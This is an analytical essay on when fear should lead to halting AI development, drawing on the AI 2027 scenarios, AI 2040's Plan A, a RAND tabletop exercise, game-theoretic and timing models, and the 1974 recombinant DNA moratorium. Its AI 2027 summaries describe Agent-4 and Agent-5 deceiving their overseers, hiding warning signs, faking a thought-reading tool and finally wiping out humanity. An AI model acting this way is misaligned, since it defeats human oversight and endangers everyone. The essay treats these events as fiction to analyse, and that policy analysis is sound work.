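OpenBrain next builds a model called Safer-1, which has to reason in written English, known as a *chain of thought*. The company avoids rewarding the model for reasoning that looks nice, since that could teach it to conceal bad intentions rather than abandon them. Other software rewords the text, which makes it hard for Safer-1 to hide coded messages in it. For large tasks, separate copies make a plan, explain it and carry it out.

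Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, because its training is largely the same as Agent-4's, but people can read its thoughts and would notice any serious plotting. According to a footnote, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, its replacement, despite the fear Agent-4 had caused. OpenBrain does so because people working alone can no longer keep up and because it believes it can keep Agent-4 under control.

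Hundreds of researchers then try different ways of training Safer-1. After each attempt they read its reasoning to see what goals it has acquired, and they discard the methods that failed. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. People can't fully understand its successor, Safer-3, but Safer-2 can, so Safer-2 helps check it. In April, Safer-3 designs Safer-4, which is superintelligent.

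Under this procedure, if researchers keep trying methods until the model's reasoning looks good, they may eventually choose one that has taught the model to write reassuring thoughts. The rewording and the other precautions make this less likely, but researchers would still be choosing methods based on the reasoning they can see. AI 2027 concedes that this ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions".

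In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, a delay of about four months. Alignment is solved in that time only because AI systems do most of the thinking and all of the programming. *AI 2027* estimates that hundreds of the best human researchers would have needed many years. If that is right, halting every advanced system would be much safer in the short run, but it would also stop most of the research that was supposed to make the halt worthwhile.

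### Who gets stopped

OpenBrain loses its lead while rebuilding its models. The President responds by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the American government direct private industry, to close the most advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain. This is the most complete halt in the story, and it applies to companies that had not built Agent-4. OpenBrain, which had built it, buys most of their computing power, and its share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The five companies' leaders go along with this because they get places in the merged project.

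China doesn't stop. In December, diplomats consider a mutual pause, an international regulator and a joint research project. Both countries have already worked on ways to verify an agreement, but neither wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the technology to detect cheating, so they do nothing. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it chooses a quick alignment method that convinces everyone in the room but fails.

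In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, most American voters want AI development to stop by March 2028, and the Vice President campaigns on having prevented OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence. OpenBrain finishes Safer-4 the following month. Some members of the alignment team beg for more time, since AI systems wrote most of the safety evidence and a mistake might be impossible to detect later, but OpenBrain's rival DeepCent is too close behind for it to wait. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, although nobody had demonstrated that it was safe, because no outsider could check the evidence.

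The American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a treaty, which DeepCent's system misrepresents to the Chinese government. Disease and poverty decline, and a bloodless coup planned by AI systems brings democracy to China. But the Oversight Committee still controls the AI and might keep that power permanently. The slowdown greatly reduces the risk of an AI takeover but does much less to prevent a small group of people from seizing power.

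### The same evidence, the other decision

The race ending also begins with a 6–4 vote, so two members of the ten-person committee determine which future follows. OpenBrain rewrites some of Agent-4's rules and retrains it a little. The warning signs disappear but the problem remains, and Agent-4 becomes more careful. It builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4.

Agent-5 soon understands what kind of evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure that none appears. It also builds a fake instrument for reading AI thoughts, which gives correct results in every test but reports that Agent-5 itself is harmless. The committee is easy to persuade because it has already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. Fewer people listen to new warnings because earlier ones, about AI-made bioweapons and floods of disinformation, have not come true.

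China offers large concessions in November in return for a treaty to pause AI. The American public mostly favours negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. By 2029 most people think somebody has solved alignment. At the end of the story the AI systems have wiped out humanity and kept only a record of its genes and some scans of human brains.

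| | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee's vote** | 6–4 to slow down | 6–4 to continue |
| **Warning signs** | Investigators confirm them | They vanish after quick fixes |
| **Agent-4** | OpenBrain shuts it down | It designs its successor |
| **Treaty to pause AI** | Neither side trusts the other | China offers one and America refuses |
| **Superintelligence** | April 2028 | December 2027 |
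| **Public mood by the end** | Calm and mostly content | Calm and mostly content |
| **Outcome** | A small committee controls aligned AI | No humans survive |

The public mood is the most worrying row of the table. People become less afraid in both endings, and for similar reasons: the economy is booming, the AI gives excellent advice and nobody has seen it do anything terrible. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain even releases to the public a version of Safer-4 that has been instructed to improve people's opinion of AI. In both stories, fear fades whether or not the AI is safe. The public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for would be a weak safeguard if the AI itself had already helped to produce it.

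### The ending nobody wrote

*AI 2027* assumes that Agent-4 is guilty in both endings, which makes slowing down look like an obvious choice when the two are compared. It has no ending in which the committee slows down, loses the lead to China and discovers that the noise tests and probes had been misleading, or in which the committee carries on and nothing goes wrong. *AI 2027* therefore fills in only the row of the first section's four-outcome table in which the danger is real.

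Those missing endings would show the harm a false alarm can do. In the story, four months of caution wipe out a two-month lead, close five companies and bring China close to war. If the suspicions about Agent-4 had been wrong, all of that would have been for nothing. Whether the committee was right to slow down depends on how often evidence like that against Agent-4 would be misleading, which can't be learned from a story.

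The two endings also differ in how the authors wrote them. They wrote the race ending first, by asking at each step what seemed most plausible. Then they went back to the branching point and looked for the most likely way people could remain in control. A note to *AI 2027* says that this was harder, because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. The slowdown ending therefore describes one way people might survive, but it does not show that slowing down would usually lead to survival. The authors prefer the decision to slow down to the decision to race, but they say they disagree with many of the choices that follow in both endings.

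### A ten-year delay

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A, the least bad plan it knows of. *AI 2040* has six named authors, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen from *AI 2027*. They recommend the plan rather than predict it, though they think it plausible enough to aim for. Kokotajlo made the same distinction in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, which also covered the most likely alternatives to the plan, including disastrous ones.

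A ten-year delay is about thirty times as long as the four-month delay in the slowdown ending. Four months is enough only if AI systems do nearly all the research and do it honestly. In ten years, people could check the work themselves, train new researchers and abandon an approach that turned out to be wrong. But they would also have to keep the agreement going through at least two American presidential elections, and cheats would have much more time.

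The hardest step is getting the two governments to agree, and the group's own forecast, *AI 2027*, is discouraging. China seeks a treaty several times in the scenario. In August 2027 it is behind, and its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. In the race ending it is further behind and offers much more, but America refuses because it is winning. Even in the slowdown ending, where the two sides are level, each fears humiliation and suspects the other of planning to cheat, and they reach an agreement only after superintelligent systems negotiate it for them. Plan A requires people to negotiate an agreement themselves, about a decade before they have a superintelligence to help.

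This is consistent, because a recommendation can set a higher standard for governments than a forecast expects them to meet, and *AI 2027* said the obstacle to a deal was more political than technical. But it means the case for Plan A depends mostly on whether political will can change. Good alignment research or verification methods would not be enough to bring about the deal.

Early readers disagreed about whether such a detailed plan could help with this. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wondered whom it was for. The commenter wrote that politicians neither know nor care about "acausal trade" (the idea that agents who can't communicate might still cooperate by predicting one another's choices), and thought much of the plan was too strange to persuade them. The criticism concerns the plan's presentation more than the plan itself, but presentation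 matters a great deal here because the proposal's main obstacle is politics.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) takes the opposite view. It asks what it would take to tell our children honestly that we rose to the occasion, and suggests that having no answer is a problem. This is a fair point, because a government can hardly aim for an outcome that nobody has worked out. But Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also helped to write *AI 2027*, so his praise is not an outside assessment. The group says that summaries don't do the plan justice, since the purpose was to work everything out step by step. That detail makes the plan easier to criticise than a slogan, but it also makes busy officials less likely to read it.

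### Would a full shutdown be safer?

Two governments willing to carry out Plan A might also be willing to dismantle the industry that makes AI chips. This would be a more thorough halt, because nobody can train a huge model without chips. It would be expensive, and shares in the chip companies would collapse. The larger difficulty is what would happen if someone cheated.

A more complete halt makes cheating harder at first, but more rewarding for anyone who manages it. Suppose one of two countries hides 100,000 chips. If both still run many more chips under supervision, the hidden ones give it little advantage. If everyone else has given theirs up, the hidden ones might be the most powerful in the world.

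*AI 2027* makes a similar argument about switching off existing chips. This is the easiest kind of agreement to verify, because inspectors can simply check that a chip is off. Each side would still assume that the other had kept a few hidden data centres. A country that kept 5 per cent of its computing power could do research about 5 per cent as fast as before. That might not matter for a few months, but over many years it would give the advantage to whichever country was better at smuggling and spying. The alternative is to let the chips run under supervision, perhaps on safer and weaker models, so that a small secret project can't catch up with the large open ones.

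This is a strong argument against a long total shutdown if the main fear is that a rival will get ahead. It is weaker if the main fear is losing control of AI, because the supervised chips would still exist if the agreement collapsed, leaving an overhang of computing power that could be used to advance AI quickly. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless could reasonably accept a greater risk of cheating to get rid of the chips.

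### Scenarios for officials

Governments and think tanks usually write several scenarios without saying which is most likely, to help officials find policies that work reasonably well in all of them. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, updates a set that the office first developed in 2023 and carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also recommends testing policies against a range of futures. It warns that AI may compress years of progress into months and outpace human oversight.

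Advocates of a halt could usefully apply this method to test a moratorium against several possible futures. It might look sensible if progress is fast and two countries lead the field, wasteful if progress slows by itself, and useless if a dozen countries can build the same systems. A plan that works only in the first of these futures is risky because one of the others may occur instead. Plan A describes one world in detail, so it cannot show how the same policy would perform in the others.

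Agreement between such scenarios is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their writers talk to one another. CFG consulted independent experts in structured sessions and gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. If two of these scenarios describe AI speeding up its own development, that may partly reflect a conversation between their writers.

### Playing the committee

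In spring 2025, RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that advises the American government, began running an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of it. The players took the parts of the senior officials who advise the U.S. President on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Between 11 and 14 people played each time, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including several who had held very senior posts, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

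In the first half, a huge cyberattack takes over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power supply. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, after intelligence agencies have established that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

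All four groups spent much of the first half discussing who was behind the attack, because the best responses to the two suspects were incompatible. If China was responsible, the players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If AI agents were responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A group that mobilised against China in the first week would have needed to ask it for help a week later.

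In *AI 2027*, the committee may not know whether Agent-4 is dangerous, but it knows which system to worry about. In the RAND exercise, the danger is plain but players don't know its source. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. That attitude helps if it leads them to disconnect a power station, but if they attack the wrong country, their justified fear could start a war instead of halting AI development.

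To get around the problem, they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening critical infrastructure defences, isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

### Wanting to switch things off

In every run, the players wanted to shut down the machines that might be infected and isolate critical infrastructure from the attack. They doubted that the government could do it, and they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown on that scale was possible. Private companies own most of the equipment, and many of the robots might have come from abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into such machines, since an attacker who controlled the software might disable any other kind. Two groups raised concerns about security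 and civil rights, because whoever controls such switches can also misuse them.

According to Smith and colleagues, the players felt that the country lacked the plan and the tools it would need, and that somebody should prepare both before a crisis. They also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, though many noted that most people with the skills to do this are employed by AI companies. In a real emergency, the government might therefore have to rely on advice from the companies it was considering stopping.

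In all four runs, the players were trying to switch off AI agents that were already out of control. This doesn't show that they would also stop companies from training new models. An official could want the first and oppose the second, perhaps because better AI might help defend against the agents already at large.

The exercise also made shutting things down an easy choice. By the second half, people had died and the briefers had confirmed that AI was the cause. No run used a scenario in which people had carried out the attack and AI was wrongly blamed. To measure how well frightened officials tell real dangers from false ones, RAND would need to run the exercise with different culprits and compare the decisions. It would also need many more than four runs, since small differences between groups could easily be due to who took part.

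RAND chose players who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, as well as others whom its own experts recommended. These players may take AI risk more seriously than the officials who would be in charge during a real crisis. They discussed courses of action that RAND had drafted in advance, and RAND changed the scenario slightly between runs. Some of the funding came from donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who have long supported work on AI risk, though RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings. Smith and colleagues use the runs to collect questions that officials would ask and tools they would want, and are leaving judgements about the best policy until they have enough runs to look for trends.

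Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 similar tabletop exercises, and on comments from more than 100 people, when they wrote *AI 2027*. They say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are in discussions of AI, and this probably made the story better. But because the games helped shape the plot, they aren't independent evidence that events would go that way. Players in any such game can also vote to slow down without losing an election or a lead over China, the two concerns that weigh most heavily on the fictional committee.

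## Formal models of when fear leads to a halt and what waiting buys

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much warning signs like those in *AI 2027* should change a person's beliefs.

### What a scare proves

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present path of AI development ends in catastrophe. Suppose also that a scare, such as an AI model breaking into another company's computers, has a 90 per cent chance of happening if the path is catastrophic and 50 per cent if it is safe.

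In 1,000 worlds like this, the path is catastrophic in 100, and 90 of those have the scare. The other 900 are safe, but 450 of them also have the scare. Of the 540 worlds with a scare, 90 are catastrophic, so somebody who sees the scare should raise their estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent.

Among worlds with a scare, five are safe for every dangerous one, and halting in a safe world gives up the benefits of AI for nothing. Halting is therefore worthwhile only if the loss it averts is more than five times the benefit it gives up. Before the scare, the loss had to be more than nine times the benefit. (The inequality in the first section also counts the benefits lost by halting in the dangerous world, which raises these figures to six and ten.) The scare should therefore change the minds only of people who put the ratio between five and nine. Someone who thinks extinction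 is a thousand times worse than delay already had good reason to halt, and someone who thinks it is only twice as bad still lacks one.

The result depends most on how often safe systems cause scares. If they did so 5 per cent of the time instead of 50, the same scare would raise the probability of catastrophe to 67 per cent, and halting would be worthwhile even if the loss it averted were only a little over half as large as the benefit forgone. Making dangerous systems certain to cause a scare would raise the probability only from 17 per cent to 18. A frightening incident can therefore be weak evidence of danger if harmless systems often produce equally frightening ones.

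A second scare would raise the estimate to about 26 per cent, but only if it was independent of the first, so ten newspaper reports of the same break-in would count as one scare.

The absence of a scare is also evidence. In the original example, if nothing alarming happens, the probability of catastrophe drops from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. This assumes that dangerous systems usually reveal the danger. If they hide their intentions, as Agent-4 tries to, and so cause scares no more often than safe systems do, neither a scare nor a quiet year is evidence of how dangerous the systems are.

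### The moratorium game

A country that is afraid also has to consider what its rivals will do. Roussel and colleagues study this problem in a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their game, two states each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it has built, while a pausing state that wins has no such risk. Pausing slows a state down, but it can still win, so a "pause" here is closer to slow and careful development than to a full stop.

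Four quantities determine what the states should do:

- The *capability gap* is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The *winner's advantage*, *W*, runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of lost control*, *C*, falls on both states, whichever of them caused it. A safe win is worth 1, so a *C* of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
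- *Technological uncertainty*, σ, blurs the link between being ahead and winning.

Let *s* be the probability that a state's own system is safe if it wins, which is 1 if the state pauses and 0.85 if it races, and let *s′* be the same for its rival. A state's expected payoff is then

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*].

The first bracket covers a win, which may be safe or catastrophic. The second covers a loss, after which the state either gets whatever the winner leaves it or shares in the catastrophe.

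If two equally capable states with *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 3 do the same thing, each wins half the time. If one races while the other pauses, the formulas in the paper's appendix give the racer an 82 per cent chance of winning. A state's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **It races** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

A state does better to pause if its rival pauses (0.50 against 0.33), but racing is less bad if its rival races. Both states would much rather pause together than race together, but if each expects the other to race, both will race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Trust because the outcome depends on whether each state believes the other will pause.

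For two equal states, changing *C* produces two of the paper's other worlds. When *C* is below about 1.6, the result is Preemption, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, because it fears its rival's victory more than a catastrophe. When *C* is above about 8.9, the result is Safe Harmony, in which each does better by pausing even if the other races.

The fourth world, Subversion, arises only if one state is well ahead. In this example, *C* is still 3, but the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states did the same thing. The leader now pauses even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. The laggard races because this is its best chance to overtake. The leader's pause still lowers the overall risk of catastrophe to about 6 per cent, from 15 per cent if both race.

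Pausing also becomes easier if winning matters less. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ has a larger effect, lowering them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In their formulas, however, one of the two states always wins, so σ works more like luck, and more luck reduces what a state gains by cutting corners.

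### When only one side is afraid

States act on the cost they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost has been rising. They cite polls, open letters and what governments did after the warnings of 2023. The Biden administration required developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and several governments set up institutes to test AI. These steps are good evidence that governments were worried, but nobody can convert them into a value of *C*, and a government can test models while racing to build them.

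If states act on perceived cost, a false alarm moves them towards a pause as much as a true one. The states also needn't be equally frightened. The paper gives both the same *C* and leaves differing beliefs to later work, so what follows is an inference from its formulas, not one of its results. It assumes two equal states, as in the first example.

Suppose one state is terrified, with a *C* of 10, and the other is fairly relaxed, with a *C* of 1. The terrified state pauses and the relaxed one races. Pausing lowers the terrified state's chance of winning from 50 per cent to 18, but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 per cent to 12. If the frightened state's *C* is 3 instead, it would rather race than let its rival win, so both states race and its fear has no effect.

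The result is better if the terrified state faces a moderately worried one with a *C* of 3. The terrified state will pause whatever its rival does, and once the rival knows this, its best choice is to pause too. So one very frightened country can start a mutual pause if the other is at least somewhat afraid.

Fading fear reverses this. Suppose two states with a *C* of 3 are both pausing, and one of them calms down until its *C* is 1. That state starts to race, and the other is then better off racing too. A pause between equals therefore lasts only while both sides are frightened enough, and it can collapse without any change in the actual danger. The pause itself might contribute to this, since a year without incidents may reassure people.

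### How much depends on 15 per cent

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of experts. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. These forecasts are about AI in general, whereas the game depends on the extra risk a country takes by racing when it could have paused, which the surveys don't measure.

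The formulas use the same number for the risk and for the speed that a state gains by cutting corners. If the risk doubles to 30 per cent, the speed gain doubles too, and the *C* at which a state would pause alone against an equal rival rises from about 8.9 to about 21. Greater danger thus makes a lone pause less likely. Using one number for both is reasonable if the danger comes from cutting corners, since cutting more of them should save more time, but it makes little sense if the technology turns out to be more dangerous than people thought.

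The choice between racing and pausing is also very coarse. Real governments can fund more safety research while development continues, and Roussel and colleagues expect this third option would sometimes be best. They also expect more than two competitors would make pauses harder to sustain. Their game is played only once, whereas real states could watch each other and change course, which might help them build trust or spot a good moment to cheat.

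The most important assumption, though, is that a state that pauses and then wins always has a safe system. The game does not model how the system becomes safe.

### How long to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does ask what research achieves during a delay. He begins with a simpler choice, between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everybody immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

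(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, and thinks the popular comparison with Russian roulette is misleading because people who don't play that game are safe.

In reality, launching later is also an option. In his timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction every year, while 2.5 per cent of people die each year of ordinary causes. The table gives some of his results for the best delay.

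| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| **10%** | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

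A higher initial risk lengthens the best delay. The best delay is shortest when safety research is either very fast or very slow, because fast research is soon finished and slow research adds too little safety to justify the deaths that occur during the wait.

The rule behind the table is to keep waiting as long as another year of research saves more expected life than the year's deaths take away. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. Rearranging the formula in Bostrom's appendix shows that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

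(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

The initial risk does not appear in this expression, so it affects how long people must wait to reach the right level, but not the level itself. To maximise average life expectancy, they should launch when the risk is about 3 per cent if research halves it every year, and about 19 per cent if research cuts it by a tenth every year. If research cuts it by only a hundredth every year, they should launch when there is a 69 per cent chance that everyone dies. Many people would take that last result as a reason to maximise something else.

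The results also change a great deal if people care less about the distant future. With a 50 per cent initial risk and research that removes a hundredth of it each year, the best choice in the table is to launch now. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years.

### The best moment for a pause

Bostrom doubts that safety research would proceed at a constant rate. He expects it to go fastest in the weeks or months after people first have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study the actual system and use it to help with the research. Progress would remain fast for perhaps another year and then slow down. In this version of the model, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", it is often worth speeding up to reach such a system sooner, and usually best to pause for a few months or years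 once it exists.

Fear doesn't always arise on this schedule. A scare that comes years too early could cause a halt when researchers have the least to work on, and people might then be less willing to halt again later. But a late halt may also be difficult, since at that stage the fictional OpenBrain had a rival two months behind it and a system that might have resisted being switched off. Bostrom's timing model includes neither problem, though he lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

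He also adds safety tests to the model. Each test fails with a probability equal to the system's current risk. The tests can quickly expose a very dangerous system, but they are poor at distinguishing a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, since the first system would pass nine times out of ten and the second eight. They still improve the expected result, because people can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results, which is closer to an exit condition than to a deadline.

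### A halt in which safety research fails

The top row of the table, where safety research achieves nothing, contains no delays, only "launch now" and "never launch". To see why, suppose in the same model that a launch has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, whether it happens now or later. Launching now gives people an average of 1,120 more years, and never launching gives them 40. If they halt for ten years and then launch, 22 per cent of them die during the halt and the survivors face the same odds, so the average drops to about 880 years.

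If the probability is 99 per cent, launching now gives an average of 14 years, never launching gives 40, and launching after a ten-year halt gives about 20. If waiting doesn't make the launch safer, every temporary halt falls between the two extremes, so the best choice is either to launch now or never to launch.

Which of the two is right depends heavily on how people value the future. The risk that divides them is 97 per cent in the basic model, but about 44 per cent if people discount future years at 3 per cent. Someone who discounts at that fairly ordinary rate and is very pessimistic about alignment could therefore use Bostrom's own equations to argue for a permanent ban.

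This reasoning assumes that people know the research will fail. If they don't, a halt could be worthwhile because it would help them find out whether it will. Medical progress could also make a fruitless halt less harmful. Bostrom estimates that if treatments developed without superintelligence were about to slow ageing by 90 per cent, people could wait 50 years at a lower risk of death than they now face in ten.

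Fruitless research has an even stronger effect on the moratorium game. Suppose that pausing slows a state down but leaves its eventual system just as dangerous as one built in a race. The risk of catastrophe is then 15 per cent whatever either state does, and a state can affect only its chance of winning, so both race, however afraid they are. Roussel and colleagues do not consider this case, but the result follows directly from their payoffs. Terrified states might prefer that nobody ever built superintelligence, but the game does not include that option.

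### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which he calls a *person-affecting* perspective, and leaves future generations to possible later work. The omission matters because extinction would also prevent all future lives. In a 2003 paper, he showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile from a wider perspective if it made extinction less likely.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, considers this a serious failing. He holds Bostrom responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if politicians might act on it, even if Bostrom can say that he is only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, let alone the risks in the model. Above all, he objects that Bostrom says nothing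 about consent in the paper. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, which is similar to the demand for "strong public buy-in" in the Statement on Superintelligence.

Bostrom responded to similar criticism in a discussion beneath the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he sees the person-affecting perspective as only one part of a more complicated ethical view, and thinks philosophers can usefully study the parts one at a time. He added that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still want someone to analyse the risks. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point about consent, because a patient who chooses surgery doesn't impose its risks on everyone else.

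Another commenter defended the narrow perspective as closer to how people behave. Birth rates are falling, politicians mostly argue about people who are already alive, and respondents in one survey did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Others replied that most people care about the future of humanity, even if they care more about their own families. Both claims can be true, and a fairly small amount of concern for humanity's future is enough to change the results.

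One reader showed this by rerunning the model on the assumption that people would sacrifice 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay cut the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years. In every case in Bostrom's table, the best delay grew to at least four years. The sacrifice does not help future generations if safety research makes no progress.

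The assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years deserves just as much suspicion. Bostrom admitted in the discussion that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate his point. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk in the first model would be 33 per cent instead of 97. In the timing model, the same change would lengthen the best delay in the case above from 8 months to almost 11 years, even if people cared nothing for future generations. Another commenter questioned whether everybody would benefit, since the treatments might go only to the rich. The case for hurrying therefore depends as much on medicine and who would have access to it as on AI safety.

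### When nobody knows how fast safety research will go

All of these delays depend on how quickly research makes AI safer, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a regulator must set rules for an AI company before learning how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling. It also wants to promise that development will finish no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that a rival can't overtake.

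In Gan's main scenario, reaching the most advanced system takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Without extra protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is about 17 months, which fits within the 30 available. But if research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both limits, and the regulator must accept either more danger or more delay.

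His model also distinguishes *step hazard*, the danger from building a more capable system, from *state hazard*, the danger from running existing ones. A pause stops step hazard but not state hazard. If a company stops all its research and uses its chips only to serve customers, as in one proposal from the AI Futures Project, its existing systems remain dangerous and nobody learns how to make the next ones safer. Such a pause would end with the most dangerous steps still ahead and no better protection against them. In Bostrom's model, the only harm from a fruitless halt is the ordinary deaths that occur during it, whereas in this model the halt can slightly increase the risk from AI itself.

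Gan instead favours doing the safety research first. The company puts all its computing power into safety for a while and then follows its original development plan, which now takes a smaller share of its computing power because the supply keeps growing. In his scenario the supply quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips for research that would originally have taken half of them. It can use the rest for more safety work.

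If productivity is only just high enough for this plan to keep both promises, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. Such a large early loss might be hard to sustain politically once the fear had faded.

These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements about AI rather than measurements, and the rival appears in the model only as a deadline. Gan cites related work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who study how fast to adopt a technology while society is still learning about its harms. His own model is about learning how to fix a dangerous system, which people may not know even after they discover how dangerous it is. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would reduce the value customers lose to caution. If the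 regulator knew that research was as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the company could keep both promises by spending seven and a half months on safety first, and customers would lose only about 4 per cent of the five-year value.

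## Other technologies halted before their safety was settled

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Researchers had just learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They didn't know how risky the results would be or how long it would take to find out, so they faced much the same problem as the regulator in Gan's model.

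This halt to *recombinant DNA* research is the most famous of several that began before anyone had established whether a technology was safe. These halts differ in what triggered them, what evidence people had, who decided, what would end them and what happened afterwards.

### Recombinant DNA

The worry began in 1971 with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. He wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg could not rule out that they would spread cancer, so he put off that part of the work. By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier method for combining DNA, and many laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

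Berg then chaired the committee that published the 1974 letter. It asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, make them produce toxins or insert DNA from animal viruses into them. The committee admitted that its concern was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate methods to stop the new molecules from spreading. The second condition was important because containing a possible danger can be much quicker than finding out whether it is real.

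In February 1975, about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss how recombinant DNA research could resume. The scientists ranked experiments by estimated risk and matched each rank with precautions, including the use of weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits and allowed most of the others to resume, seven months after the letter that had called for a pause. Researchers knew little more about the hazards than they had in 1974, and many of the rankings were educated guesses.

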